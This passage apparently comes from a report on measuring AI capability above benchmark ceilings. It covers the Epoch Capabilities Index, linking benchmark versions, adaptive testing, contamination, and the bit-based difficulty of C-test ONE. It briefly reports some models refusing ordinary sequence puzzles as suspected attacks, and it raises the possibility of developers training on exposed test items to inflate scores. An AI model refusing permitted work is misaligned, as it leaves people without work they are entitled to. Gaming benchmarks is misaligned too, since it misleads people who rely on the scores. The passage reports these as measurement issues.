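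The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If an acceleration is as likely as not, and the method never misses a real one, a positive result raises the probability to only about 72%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible changes for further study.

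When applied to real scores, it put a breakpoint in April 2024, after which the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of the twofold threshold the researchers had set. Given the false alarms, this result would be weak evidence by itself, but growth in METR's time horizons also seemed to speed up in 2024, by a factor of about 1.75. Epoch AI's staff page *Alexander Barry* summarises a later report, from April 2026, in which three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. As with pupils' growth, a change of pace on one scale could look different on another, so agreement between separately built measures is stronger evidence than the fit of any single one.

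### The current Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's public index, the ECI, grew out of the same work and uses the same formula, now with 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by minimising the squared errors, with a small penalty on large values. Epoch AI still uses this method for separate indices in areas such as mathematics, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*. But in November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Barry moved the general index to a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for every system and benchmark (*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, 2026).

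Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a scale whose origin and unit are now fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two values have no uncertainty by definition, and every other system's 90% interval describes its position relative to them. The numbers 130 and 150 are purely conventional, and Epoch AI notes that a value means nothing in isolation. Because the fit estimates everything together, new data can also shift a system's value even if that system has not been retested.

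Those two systems scored 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale, so the trend of 0.55 units a year is roughly 13 ECI points a year. Progress since then has been faster. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, 24 points above GPT-5, which was released 15 months earlier. The comparison is rough because both the benchmarks and the method have changed.

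The treatment of extreme scores matters most for saturation. The Bayesian method can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI counts a perfect score as 99.9%, much as Rasch analysts subtract a fraction of a mark from a pupil's full marks. The prior for capability is flat over a very wide range, so it hardly pulls estimates for strong systems towards the average. Without another safeguard, the estimate for a system with perfect scores on every test would depend largely on the 99.9% rule. To guard against this, Epoch AI includes a system only if at least four of its scores, after adjustment to a common range, lie between 10% and 90%.

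### Where the ceiling goes

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* described the index as "saturation-proof". This is right in one important respect, since the index can compare two systems that have both saturated an old benchmark, provided they get different scores on harder ones. It can also estimate how far each system's ability is above the old benchmark's ceiling, which neither a correction for censoring nor an adjusted perfect score can do from the old benchmark's results alone.

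For example, in Epoch AI's documentation, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. The table gives the scores the formula predicts for both. Its last column is for the most difficult tier of FrontierMath and comes from two values in *A benchmark is a sensor*, which used a simpler version of the index.

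| ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 59% | 72% | 9% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% | 42% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% | 93% |
| 190 | 97% | 99.99% | 99.7% |

A system with an ECI of about 159 is predicted to score 95% on ARC-AGI. A system at 174 is therefore about 15 points past the level at which ARC-AGI stops being useful. According to Barry's staff page at Epoch AI, the leading systems have gained about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so 15 points is about a year's progress. An analyst would want this kind of answer for a saturated benchmark with good links to harder ones.

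In the same table, all three predicted scores are at least 97% at 190, so two systems at 190 and 200 would be hard to tell apart. Linking raises the ceiling only as far as the hardest benchmarks that still separate systems, and raising it further requires harder benchmarks. The index's formula has no maximum value, as Epoch AI says, but a system that scored above 90% on every benchmark would fail the four-score rule and get no ECI.

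Precision falls well before that point. In *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 gives an ECI of 161.6 with an error of 0.75, while 95% gives 176 with an error of 4. That calculation assumes scores are equally noisy at every level, but the article notes that they vary less near the extremes. The current ECI allows for this. Under its assumptions, the error at 95% would be about 2.3 times the error at 50%, instead of 5.3 times, and the error at 99% would be five times the error at 50%.

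Even the more favourable calculation assumes that each benchmark's curve rises to 100%. If faulty answer keys keep scores below that, the fit may overestimate the benchmark's difficulty. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore proposes giving each benchmark its own upper limit, though this limit is hard to estimate without examinees whose ability is far above the test's difficulty.

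The scale also lags behind new benchmarks, because a new benchmark can extend it only after some systems with useful scores on older benchmarks have scored in its middle range. The most recent systems matter most to users, but their position on the scale depends on the benchmarks whose difficulty is least certain.

### Costa's audit

A new version of a benchmark can change its scale as well as its difficulty. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, looked for such changes in public records up to August 2026. One comparison used seven systems with time horizons from both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's measure. Costa took the base-2 logarithm of each time horizon, so that one unit is a doubling, and fitted a straight line relating the new values to the old.

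The slope, which corresponds to A in the school example, was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. It stayed between 1.126 and 1.275 when Costa left out one system at a time. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor. With a slope of 1.206, a horizon 16 times as long as another in the old version would be about 28 times as long in the new one. An analyst who joined old and new values into one series could mistake part of this widening for faster progress.

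The uncertainty grows with distance from the shared systems. A system four doublings above their average in the old version should be about 4.8 doublings above it in the new one, but the interval for the slope gives a range of 4.1 to 5.6, and the horizon at the top of that range is almost three times as long as at the bottom. Ordinary regression also assumes that the old horizons contain no error, which usually makes the slope too shallow, so the true stretch could be larger. Costa recommends a method that allows for errors in both versions.

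The second comparison was between MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with more answer options and more reasoning. Six systems had taken both. In raw percentages the slope was 1.312, so gaps between systems looked about 31% wider on the new test. In logits it was 0.976, with an interval from 0.793 to 1.159, so the gaps looked about the same. With logarithms of the percentages it was 1.984. Costa treats this comparison as a stress test because the two benchmarks don't measure quite the same thing. The different slopes show that an analyst can't say whether a new benchmark widens the differences between systems without first choosing a scale for the scores.

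Neither comparison had enough systems to settle the question. Each had an 80% chance of detecting a stretch of around 25%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% stretch as reliably would require about 31 shared systems for the METR versions and 23 for the MMLU pair, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. Five systems in Epoch AI's list had scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME.

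Choosing systems better could reduce those numbers. Costa proposes that whoever revises a benchmark should test both versions on a panel of systems from several developers, chosen to cover the range of scores on the old version. The newest systems may add little, because if they have saturated the old version, their scores near 100% barely help to estimate the slope. The panel needs older or weaker systems that still make mistakes on the old version and get a fair number of items right on the new one. If no such systems exist, because the new version begins where the old one ends, the benchmark's developers need a third test of intermediate difficulty to link the two versions.

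## Adaptive testing and the limits of the item pool

Once linking has put items of many difficulties on one scale, an examiner can give different pupils different items. An adaptive test chooses each new item based on the pupil's answers so far, so an able pupil soon stops getting easy ones. This works like out-of-level testing, except that nobody has to guess beforehand which pupils need the harder paper. The test draws from a pool of items whose difficulties its makers have already estimated.

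### How the algorithm works

The computer starts with a provisional estimate of ability, usually 0, the average for the group. It then picks the unused item with the most information at that estimate. In the Rasch model, this is the item whose difficulty is closest to the estimate, because an item gives the most information when the examinee has an even chance of answering it correctly. In the two-parameter model, a more discriminating item may give more information even if its difficulty is slightly further from the estimate. After each answer, the computer re-estimates ability from all the answers so far and chooses again. The early estimates are usually Bayesian, because there is no finite maximum likelihood estimate when every answer so far is correct.

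Two kinds of rule restrict which items an adaptive test can choose. Content rules keep the test balanced across a subject. Exposure rules keep the most informative items from appearing in nearly every test, for instance by choosing at random among the five best items. Both slightly reduce precision, and content rules can also lower the ceiling. If a quarter of a mathematics test must cover statistics and the hardest statistics items have a difficulty of 2, a quarter of the items a very able pupil sees will be no harder than 2, even if the algebra items go up to 4.

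The test stops after a fixed number of items, or when the standard error falls below a target. Tests that use a target usually have a maximum length as well.

Suppose a pool has plenty of items at every half logit from −3 to 3, and the computer uses the Rasch model with a normal prior (mean 0, standard deviation 2). An able examinee's first six items might go like this:

| Item | Difficulty | Answer | New estimate | Standard error (logits) |
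|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | right | 1.0 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.0 | right | 1.8 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 2.0 | right | 2.5 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 2.5 | right | 3.1 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 3.0 | wrong | 2.6 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 2.5 | right | 3.0 | 0.87 |

Four right answers take the estimate past 3, and the first mistake brings it back down. The mistake also reduces the standard error more than either of the two right answers before it, because the estimate now lies among the item difficulties instead of above them all. If the examinee had instead got the fifth item right and then another of difficulty 3, the estimate would be 3.9, and the pool would have no harder items left.

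### Efficiency and range

Adaptive testing has two possible benefits, which people often confuse. It measures ability more efficiently within the range of its item pool because it asks few questions that are far too easy or too hard for the examinee. It can also raise the ceiling, but only if the pool contains harder items than the test it replaces. A fixed test made up of the same hard items would raise the ceiling just as far, but it would be poorly suited to weaker examinees.

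The table shows how many items an examinee needs for a standard error of 0.3 logits when the hardest items in the pool have a difficulty of 3.

| Ability (θ) | Chance on the hardest items | Items needed | Compared with a matched examinee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 45 | 1 |
| 4 | 73% | 57 | 1.3 times |
| 5 | 88% | 106 | 2.4 times |
| 6 | 95% | 246 | 5.5 times |
| 7 | 98% | 630 | 14 times |

The test is still usable for an examinee two logits above the hardest items if the examiner can make it longer, but it's hardly practical at four logits above. These figures are optimistic because they assume an unlimited supply of items at difficulty 3. Suppose the pool has 300 items spread evenly from −3 to 3. An examinee at θ = 5 who answered all 300 would still have a standard error of 0.41, and one at θ = 7 would have a standard error of 1.06. A better selection rule wouldn't reduce these errors,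 because both examinees have already answered every item.

An examiner can often tell from the percentage of right answers when an adaptive test has run out of hard enough items. If the pool has items that match the examinee's ability and guessing is rare, the success rate settles at about 50%, however able the examinee is. A rate of 90% late in the test means the remaining items are too easy.

### MAP Growth

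MAP Growth, the test that Hujar used to study pupils above the ceiling of a state test, has an item pool deep enough to measure most pupils almost as precisely as a test of its length can. Its publisher, NWEA, reports scores in RIT points, with ten points to the logit. A mathematics test has about 50 items, and under the Rasch model the smallest possible standard error for 50 items is 2.8 points. NWEA's *Making sense of standard error of measurement* reports a typical standard error of about three points, with little difference between pupils above, on and below grade level.

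The item pool for MAP Growth, an adaptive test, isn't confined to one grade. *Simulation Study for Evaluating MAP Growth Item Pools with Grade-Level Constraints* (Li and Meyer, 2019) compared the full pool with one restricted to the pupil's own grade and one that also included the grades on either side. For eighth-grade mathematics, these pools held 6,657, 718 and 2,824 items respectively. The study simulated 500 pupils at each of several ability levels. In mathematics, the average standard error was 3.16 points with the restricted pools and under 3 with the other two. Those two performed about equally well, so adding one grade on each side brought most of the benefit.

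In mathematics, the restricted pool performed worst at the bottom of the scale. For an eighth-grader two standard deviations below the mean, a test from that pool would have to be 2.8 times as long to match one from the full pool. Grade-level rules can therefore harm weak pupils at least as much as strong ones. Li and Meyer also cite a 2015 simulation by Wei and Lin, in which items from neighbouring grades improved measurement for high and low performers but made no difference for those in the middle.

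NWEA has since changed the algorithm to prioritize grade-level items to fit the curriculum, but it still uses items from other grades when a pupil needs them. NWEA's *MAP Growth Technical Report for 2024–2025* (2026) reports that high performers get more above-grade items and that the standard error is roughly constant across the ability range, though slightly higher in the top and bottom tenths.

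An average over the top tenth of pupils is good evidence about most high scorers but weaker evidence about exceptional ones, because it mainly reflects pupils near the cutoff rather than those who are one in ten thousand. The ablest eighth-graders in Li and Meyer's mathematics simulation were only about two standard deviations above the mean. Strong pupils also have fewer harder items available as they get older, since a third-grader can move up to items for older children but few of these remain for a pupil in the highest grade.

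### What adaptive benchmarks save

For AI systems, the usual reason for adaptive testing is to reduce cost. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks, which test, for example, whether a model refuses harmful requests or answers truthfully. "Ability" here means a tendency to behave in the way the benchmark rewards. They calibrated the items on three-quarters of the models and tried the adaptive test on the rest. On three of the benchmarks, about ten items gave a good estimate of the full score, which cut the cost by 97 to 99%.

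Ten items chosen at random would have shortened the test just as much, but adaptive selection gave errors 18 to 34% lower. This advantage fell to between 4 and 21% at 25 items. At 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,815 multiple-choice medical questions from a Chinese national examination, calibrated on more than 40,000 medical students. In simulations, an adaptive test needed 58 items on average to reach a standard error of 0.316, while random selection needed 89. Most of the reduction from 2,815 items therefore came from accepting a less precise estimate, and adaptive selection cut the remaining length by about a third.

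Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built a larger system called ATLAS. They calibrated five public benchmarks from an online leaderboard with the three-parameter model, using between 3,467 and 4,680 LLMs for each. The test starts at θ = 0, chooses at random among the five most informative items, and stops at a target standard error of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. It used an average of 30 to 89 items, depending on the benchmark. On HellaSwag, a 5,600-item test of common-sense inference, ability estimates from 41 items differed from the full-benchmark estimates by 0.157 on average.

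The algorithm had far fewer questions to choose from in MMLU's small subjects. College chemistry had only 77 usable questions, and with the strictest target every model had to answer all 77.

### Whether adaptive benchmarks measure higher

ATLAS can separate models that have the same percentage correct. Two models scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, but one did better on the harder items and got an ability estimate of 1.2, compared with 0.6 for the other. This improves resolution among systems that still make mistakes. The improvement comes more from the item response model than from adaptive selection, since the full benchmark allows the same comparison.

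Li and colleagues' main check can't show that the short test has a higher ceiling than the whole benchmark, because it measures how closely the short test reproduces the whole benchmark's estimate. A short test that passed perfectly would have the same ceiling. They also discarded items on which the several thousand models' answers hardly varied, which removed every item that all the models failed. Those items might have been useful for measuring a stronger system. For one benchmark, calibration on models released before May 2024 still worked on later models, but less well than with a random split of models. The average error at the strictest target was 0.126, compared with 0.084 for the random split.

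Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing whether adaptive methods help with saturation in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They fitted the two-parameter model to 102 language models' results on six benchmarks, then used it to follow six other language models during training, evaluating between 61 and 94 saved versions of each. The computer always chose the most informative item, and each test had a fixed length of between 10 and 500 items per benchmark.

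With 10 items, the method predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark with an error of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for the percentage correct on random items. With 500 items, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1 places.

Hofmann and colleagues measured saturation by checking how steadily scores rose during training. On HellaSwag, one model's percentage correct levelled off over the last 30% of training, while its adaptive ability estimate kept rising. Averaged over the benchmarks, the rank correlation between training progress and score was 0.79 for the percentage correct on 500 random items, 0.85 for an ability estimate from random items and 0.88 for the adaptive test. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from weighting the items by difficulty and discrimination, and one-third from choosing them adaptively.

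This postpones saturation, because HellaSwag's hard items no longer count the same as its many easy ones, but it doesn't raise the limit set by the hardest items. Hofmann and colleagues note that the items no calibration model solved all get effectively the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test would quickly give a stronger model those items, but how hard each one is would be unknown, as with a new benchmark that every model fails. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the calibration regularly with new models' results.

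In the medical test, OpenAI's o1 was above the difficulty range of the item pool. Item difficulties run from −1.11 to 1.44, with most close to 0, while o1's ability estimate from the full set of questions was 2.25. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was near the middle of the pool, needed 23 items to reach the target precision, while o1 needed 73. It got 90% of them right, almost the same as its 91% on the full set. An adaptive test with enough hard items would have brought that figure down towards 50%. The method still worked because o1 was less than one logit above the hardest item. A much stronger system would get nearly everything right, and the test would lengthen as steeply as in the table above.

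Zheng and colleagues report that the short tests ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full set. That is surprisingly good for a test with a standard error of about 0.3, because many neighbouring models were less than 0.1 apart. A second run would probably change some of the rankings. The test can't reliably identify the best of the top three models, because their full-set estimates span only 0.08.

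Adaptive selection reduced the number of items needed in all four projects. Only Hofmann and colleagues show much improvement near the top of a benchmark, and even there the measurable range ends at the hardest items that at least one calibration model could answer.

### Exposure and training data

Every use of an item makes it a little less secure. Pupils may pass questions from a school test on to each other. An AI system may be tested through its developer's servers, which then hold a copy of the questions. If the developer trains on them, that exposure may carry over to every later version of the system.

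Adaptive testing gives a system fewer items in one sitting, but it concentrates use on the items that suit the strongest systems. An item near the top of the pool might appear in 2% of all tests but in nearly every test that a leading system takes. Because average exposure can hide this, *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026) also tracks the highest exposure within any single ability band.

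The ATLAS figures suggest this kind of concentration. With the loosest target, each model got about 30 of the 5,600 HellaSwag items. Averaged over the whole pool, each item would go to about 0.5% of the models, but Li and colleagues report an average exposure of 4.8%. The two figures agree if the reported average covers only items that at least one model received. In that case, the models received only about 620 different items in total, and a developer who wanted to raise a score would need to target only those.

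Memorised items can badly inflate the ability estimate from an adaptive test. Suppose a system at θ = 2 has memorised a random 20% of the pool and always gets those items right. The algorithm raises the difficulty until the system succeeds half the time, which now happens at about 2.5, so the estimate is half a logit too high. If the system has memorised half the pool, its success rate never falls to 50%, however hard the other items are, so the algorithm keeps raising the difficulty until it is giving only the hardest items. In a pool that ends at difficulty 3, the estimate settles roughly one and a half logits too high, and the system's ability appears to be above the range the pool covers.

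*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) appears from its title to find that contamination mostly preserves rankings. This is reassuring for anyone choosing between systems, but it doesn't help an analyst estimate how far a system is above a ceiling, because that depends on the level of the scores as well as their order.

Keeping the item pool secret helps, but testing can weaken that secrecy. Zheng and colleagues chose a non-public set of questions to avoid leaks, but to validate their short test they gave all 2,815 questions to every model, many of which they accessed through companies' online services. An evaluator who used only the adaptive test would have sent each company about 37 questions, but would never have known how well the short test matched the full one.

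The other defence is to replace items regularly. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a set of programming problems in obscure languages, is scheduled to receive new private problems every six months, starting in November 2026. Each refresh brings at least 40 problems written after the previous models' training. The organisers plan to run every listed model on the old and new sets together, which provides the shared examinees needed for linking. But the new problems come from the same distribution as the old ones, so they should be about equally hard. The refresh therefore restores the pool's secrecy but does not raise its ceiling unless an added language proves harder.

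## Items whose difficulty is known before anyone solves them

Item response theory estimates an item's difficulty from the abilities of those who solve it and those who don't. If nobody solves it, the responses give only a lower bound on its difficulty. Suppose ten AI systems at θ = 4 all fail an item that follows the Rasch model. If its difficulty were below about 5, there would be at least a 95% chance that at least one would solve it. The examiner can therefore be fairly confident that the difficulty is above about 5, but can't tell how far above.

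When testing pupils, an examiner can estimate an item's difficulty by trying it on an older group. For a benchmark aimed above every existing AI system, designers have to estimate difficulty from the items themselves. They can rate what each item demands, build it around a hidden solution, or measure the complexity of the rule behind it.

### Rating what an item demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 scales for rating the demands of a task. Each runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how much work it requires. Each level has three example items. The researchers used a language model to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in common benchmarks.

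In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the examinee must say where Sally will look. The puzzle may rate 4 for understanding other people's minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The scale for the amount of work separates how hard an item's steps are from how many steps it has. Suppose an item consists of ten simple additions that must all be correct. A system that gets each one right 98% of the time will pass the item about 82% of the time. An IRT calibration would therefore rate the item as harder than a single addition, although the individual additions are no harder.

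To measure a system, Zhou and colleagues give it the rated items, plot its success rate against the demand level on each scale, and read an ability from each curve, which produces a profile of 18 abilities. In their simplified example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is 2 and the task demands 4. Unlike an ability estimate from IRT, this profile doesn't depend on which other systems took the test.

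They also trained a program to predict from an item's ratings whether a given system would solve it. Across 15 language models, it predicted better than programs that used the items' text, especially on tasks and benchmarks left out of its training. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something general about difficulty. But those tasks came from existing benchmarks and weren't chosen to be harder than the rest, so the result doesn't show that the ratings can rank unsolved items correctly.

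Zhou and colleagues say their scales don't saturate, and an item's rating does stay the same when AI systems improve. However, "5+" means 5 or above, so it works like a censored score, and two items with very different demands can both receive it. Researchers could add more levels, but they would have to describe what a level-8 problem requires and find examples. Nobody knows what solving an open research problem requires, so a rater can easily mistake a problem with a short, overlooked solution for a very deep one.

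### Problems built around a hidden solution

Some problems are easy to make and check but hard to solve. In 1991, according to Scientific American, RSA Security published a list of numbers, each the product of large secret primes, and offered cash prizes for factoring them. Anyone can check an answer by multiplying the primes, without knowing how the solver found them. Eric Lu, who factored the 260-digit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026, gave very few details of his method, but *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026) lists the larger prime, so anyone can verify the factorization by dividing RSA-260 by it.

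The difficulty of these items comes from a formula. The fastest known method for large numbers on ordinary computers is the number field sieve, and the work it needs to factor a number N grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The table applies this formula to five lengths, measured in binary digits, or bits.

| Number | Length (bits) | Work relative to RSA-250 | First factored |
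|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | 1 | February 2020 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 2.6 | 3 September 2026 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 6.7 | 19 September 2026 |
| RSA-1024 | 1,024 | 200 | not yet |
| RSA-2048 | 2,048 | 230 billion | not yet |

Cryptographers also express difficulty in bits. *New RSA number factored* puts RSA-260 at about 74 bits, which makes it as hard to break as a secret key of 74 random binary digits. Each extra bit in such a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try.

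The formula ranks the numbers by difficulty, but the amount of computation needed to factor them changes. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the computation took about 2,700 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year), spread over tens of thousands of machines and a few months. To factor RSA-896, Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt existing software to graphics processors (GPUs), and he published the prime factors in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that this took about 30 GPU-years over ten days, so the harder number was factored in less time.

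*Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes that year's records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics. Two months after the RSA-896 record, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents working with cryptographers had found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys. The amount of computation the best known method needs is only an upper bound on a problem's difficulty, because nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible.

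A theoretical advance can undermine the reasoning behind a whole family of items. An examiner could choose hidden true-or-false values for a set of variables, then write three-variable conditions that those values satisfy. The 3-SAT problem is to find values that meet all the conditions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed for the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

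An examiner who had relied on the hypothesis to say how fast difficulty grows would need a new argument. The refutation concerns growth at very large sizes, so it doesn't by itself make puzzles of practical size easier. It also doesn't change the factoring formula, since the number field sieve already ran in less than exponential time.

Factoring items would reveal little about ability even if their difficulties were reliable. Any system that can run the public software can factor as large a number as its computing budget allows, so a system that factors RSA-896 when another stops at RSA-260 may only have had 2.6 times as much computing power. If an examiner gave every system the same budget, the size of the number factored would depend more on how well each system improved the method. But a system that found a much better method might go straight from 900 bits to 2,048, and the formula would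 no longer describe how hard either number was.

### Difficulty measured in bits

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) introduced C-test ONE, in which examinees continue a sequence generated by a hidden rule. The test updates one that Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998. Each item's difficulty comes from a measure of complexity that the mathematician Leonid Levin proposed in 1973.

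Levin's measure adds a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes to run, and uses the program with the smallest sum. The sum reflects how long a systematic search would take. A computer that tries all possible programs, giving short ones more time than long ones, finds a program of length ℓ that runs for τ steps within about 2^ℓ × τ steps. The base-2 logarithm of that figure is ℓ + log₂ τ, so each extra bit in the sum doubles the search time.

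In the new test, a language model acts as the computer and a hint in English acts as the program. An item's difficulty is

the minimum over hints p of [−log₂ P(p | terms shown) + log₂ τ]

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the hint after reading the start of the sequence, and τ is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) it generates while working out the continuation. A hint with a probability of one in a thousand costs about 10 bits. If the model can continue the sequence unaided, the hint costs nothing. The main reference model is Qwen3-14B, which is far weaker than the leading systems.

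One item cycles through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week, beginning "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday". The examinee sees 13 terms, including the tastes sweet, sour, salty and bitter, and must give the next term, which is the fifth taste, umami. Without a hint, Qwen3-14B answered "sweet", restarting the list of tastes. It made the same mistake with the hint "basic tastes", which is 30.8 bits. With the hint "5 basic tastes", which is 31.6 bits, it answered correctly after 1,184 tokens. The tokens add 10.2 bits, so the item's difficulty is 41.8 bits. Twelve examinees each tried the item three times and got it right on 14 of the 36 attempts. Their most common wrong answer was also "sweet".

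### Excluding ambiguous sequences

A sequence can have more than one reasonable continuation. After a, b, b, c, c, the next letter could be c, if the nth letter of the alphabet appears n times, or d, if every letter after a appears twice. The test either leaves out such an item or shows more terms until one continuation clearly has the simplest explanation.

Under the rule, a rival explanation makes an item ambiguous if it fits the terms shown, continues the sequence differently, and has a length in bits no greater than that of the shortest correct explanation plus a margin. The margin is the length of the shortest clause that adds an exception, which is 20.6 bits for Qwen3-14B. With a wider margin, the explanation "the same rule, but with a different next term" could make every item ambiguous.

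The shortest full description of the stars-and-tastes sequence is 131.5 bits long, so the limit for rival descriptions is 152.1 bits. With only five terms shown, a rival that repeats those five forever takes 138.9 bits, which is below the limit, so the item is ambiguous. With 13 terms shown, the shortest rival takes 165.0 bits, which is above the limit, so the item passes.

This check depends on which rival descriptions it includes and how concisely they are worded. Another language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, writes most of them. For this item, it proposed a version with only four tastes, which continues with "sweet", but the wording was too long to count. A description with four tastes need not be much longer than one with five. If a shorter wording had come within the limit, the test would have counted "sweet" as a reasonable answer and rejected the item at that length.

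### Results for twelve examinees

Gemini 3.6 Flash generated 151 items. For 107 of them, rerunning the rule produced the same sequence, and 71 of those passed the ambiguity check. Qwen3-14B could continue 51 of the 71, either unaided or with a hint, and those 51 received a difficulty. The examinees ranged from two small open models to GPT-5.6-sol, and an attempt counted as correct only if all five requested terms were right.

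The rank correlation between an item's difficulty in bits and the examinees' average success on it was −0.79, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to −0.67. Hernández-Orallo fitted a curve to each examinee's results and took the difficulty at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success as the examinee's ability. GPT-5.6-sol had the highest estimated ability, about 160 bits. Its fitted success rate falls below one in three at 190 bits, and the hardest item is at 380 bits, so the test extends about 190 bits beyond the level where the strongest examinee mostly fails.

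Only ten items lie in that upper range. GPT-5.6-sol solved two of them on most of its attempts, and the 95% interval for its success rate there runs from 3% to 56%. All six of the strongest examinees failed the same seven items on most attempts. The test therefore contains items that are very hard for current systems, but too few of them to show how quickly success falls as difficulty rises.

### How well the bits track difficulty at the top

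Hernández-Orallo works through four items in detail. The table shows their difficulties under the main reference model and two others. A dash means that the model couldn't continue the sequence from any hint tried, so the item has no difficulty value under that model.

| Rule behind the sequence | Qwen3-14B (bits) | Qwen3-8B (bits) | Phi-4-reasoning (bits) | Correct attempts out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
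| Stars, tastes and weekdays in turn | 41.8 | 74.9 | – | 14 |
| Reversed month names, cut to three letters and numbered | 50.3 | 113.5 | 127.7 | 21 |
| Two numbers, doubled modulo 118 and written as chemical elements | 200.7 | – | – | 6 |
| Snooker balls, each with a number from a chain of arithmetic steps | 302.9 | – | – | 0 |

The number of bits depends heavily on the reference model. For the months sequence, Qwen3-14B needed only the hint "Month names reversed", while the other two models needed the full rule. Across the whole test, abilities measured with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B. The ranking of examinees was still almost the same with all three models, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99.

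Each value is also an upper bound, because the test includes only a limited number of hints. For the months sequence, it left out "Months reversed", which would have taken 1.5 fewer bits than the winning hint. The possible error is larger for hard items. On the snooker sequence, only the original rule worked, and it took more bits than any other hint tried.

A more serious problem is that examinees don't have to search the way the measure assumes. A blind search for a 190-bit rule would take about 10⁵⁷ steps, yet GPT-5.6-sol solved two items above 190 bits with at most 16,000 tokens per attempt. It may have found the rules piece by piece. A rule that can be found this way can be far easier than another with the same number of bits. For example, if a 200-bit rule consists of ten 20-bit parts that a solver can discover and check separately, finding them all takes about ten million tries instead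 of 2²⁰⁰.

The two hardest sequences in the table fit this explanation. In the chemical-elements sequence, GPT-5.6-sol worked out the doubling and the modulus on every attempt but missed that there were two numbers. Claude Sonnet 5 got it right all three times. The examinees saw 60 terms, enough to show that blocks of the sequence repeat, so some could have copied the answer without finding the rule. The arithmetic in the snooker sequence includes squaring a number, adding its digits and reversing the result, which hides the intermediate steps. Nearly all the examinees continued the colours correctly but got the numbers wrong.

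Among items above 101 bits, the correlation between difficulty and the six strongest examinees' success was −0.48, stronger than the −0.31 for the length of the original rule in characters but much weaker than the −0.79 over all items. Simpler measures also did fairly well over all items. The number of bits needed to write the terms shown, which ignores the rule, had a correlation of −0.68, and the data are not sufficient to show that the full measure is better. Leaving out running time gave −0.78, because running time adds so few bits (only 20 for a million tokens).

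Anthropic's models in their ordinary form refused at least once on 22 of the 51 items, including eight of the ten above 190 bits, perhaps because their safety filters misclassified strange sequences as attacks. Hernández-Orallo therefore used versions that pass refused requests to another model, which probably supplied about two-fifths of the answers credited to Claude Fable 5.1. The remaining refusals count as failures, but treating them as missing left the main correlation at −0.79. GPT-5.6-sol refused nothing, so refusals don't affect the estimate of how far the test extends above it.

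The scale has a ceiling too, since an item gets a difficulty only if the reference model can carry out its rule. A stronger reference model could handle harder items, but it would probably need shorter hints for the existing ones and so give them fewer bits. Replacing the reference model would therefore require a new link between the old and new scales. (Hernández-Orallo argues that only the size of the unit changes, a claim that a later section examines.)

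### From sequences to wider ability

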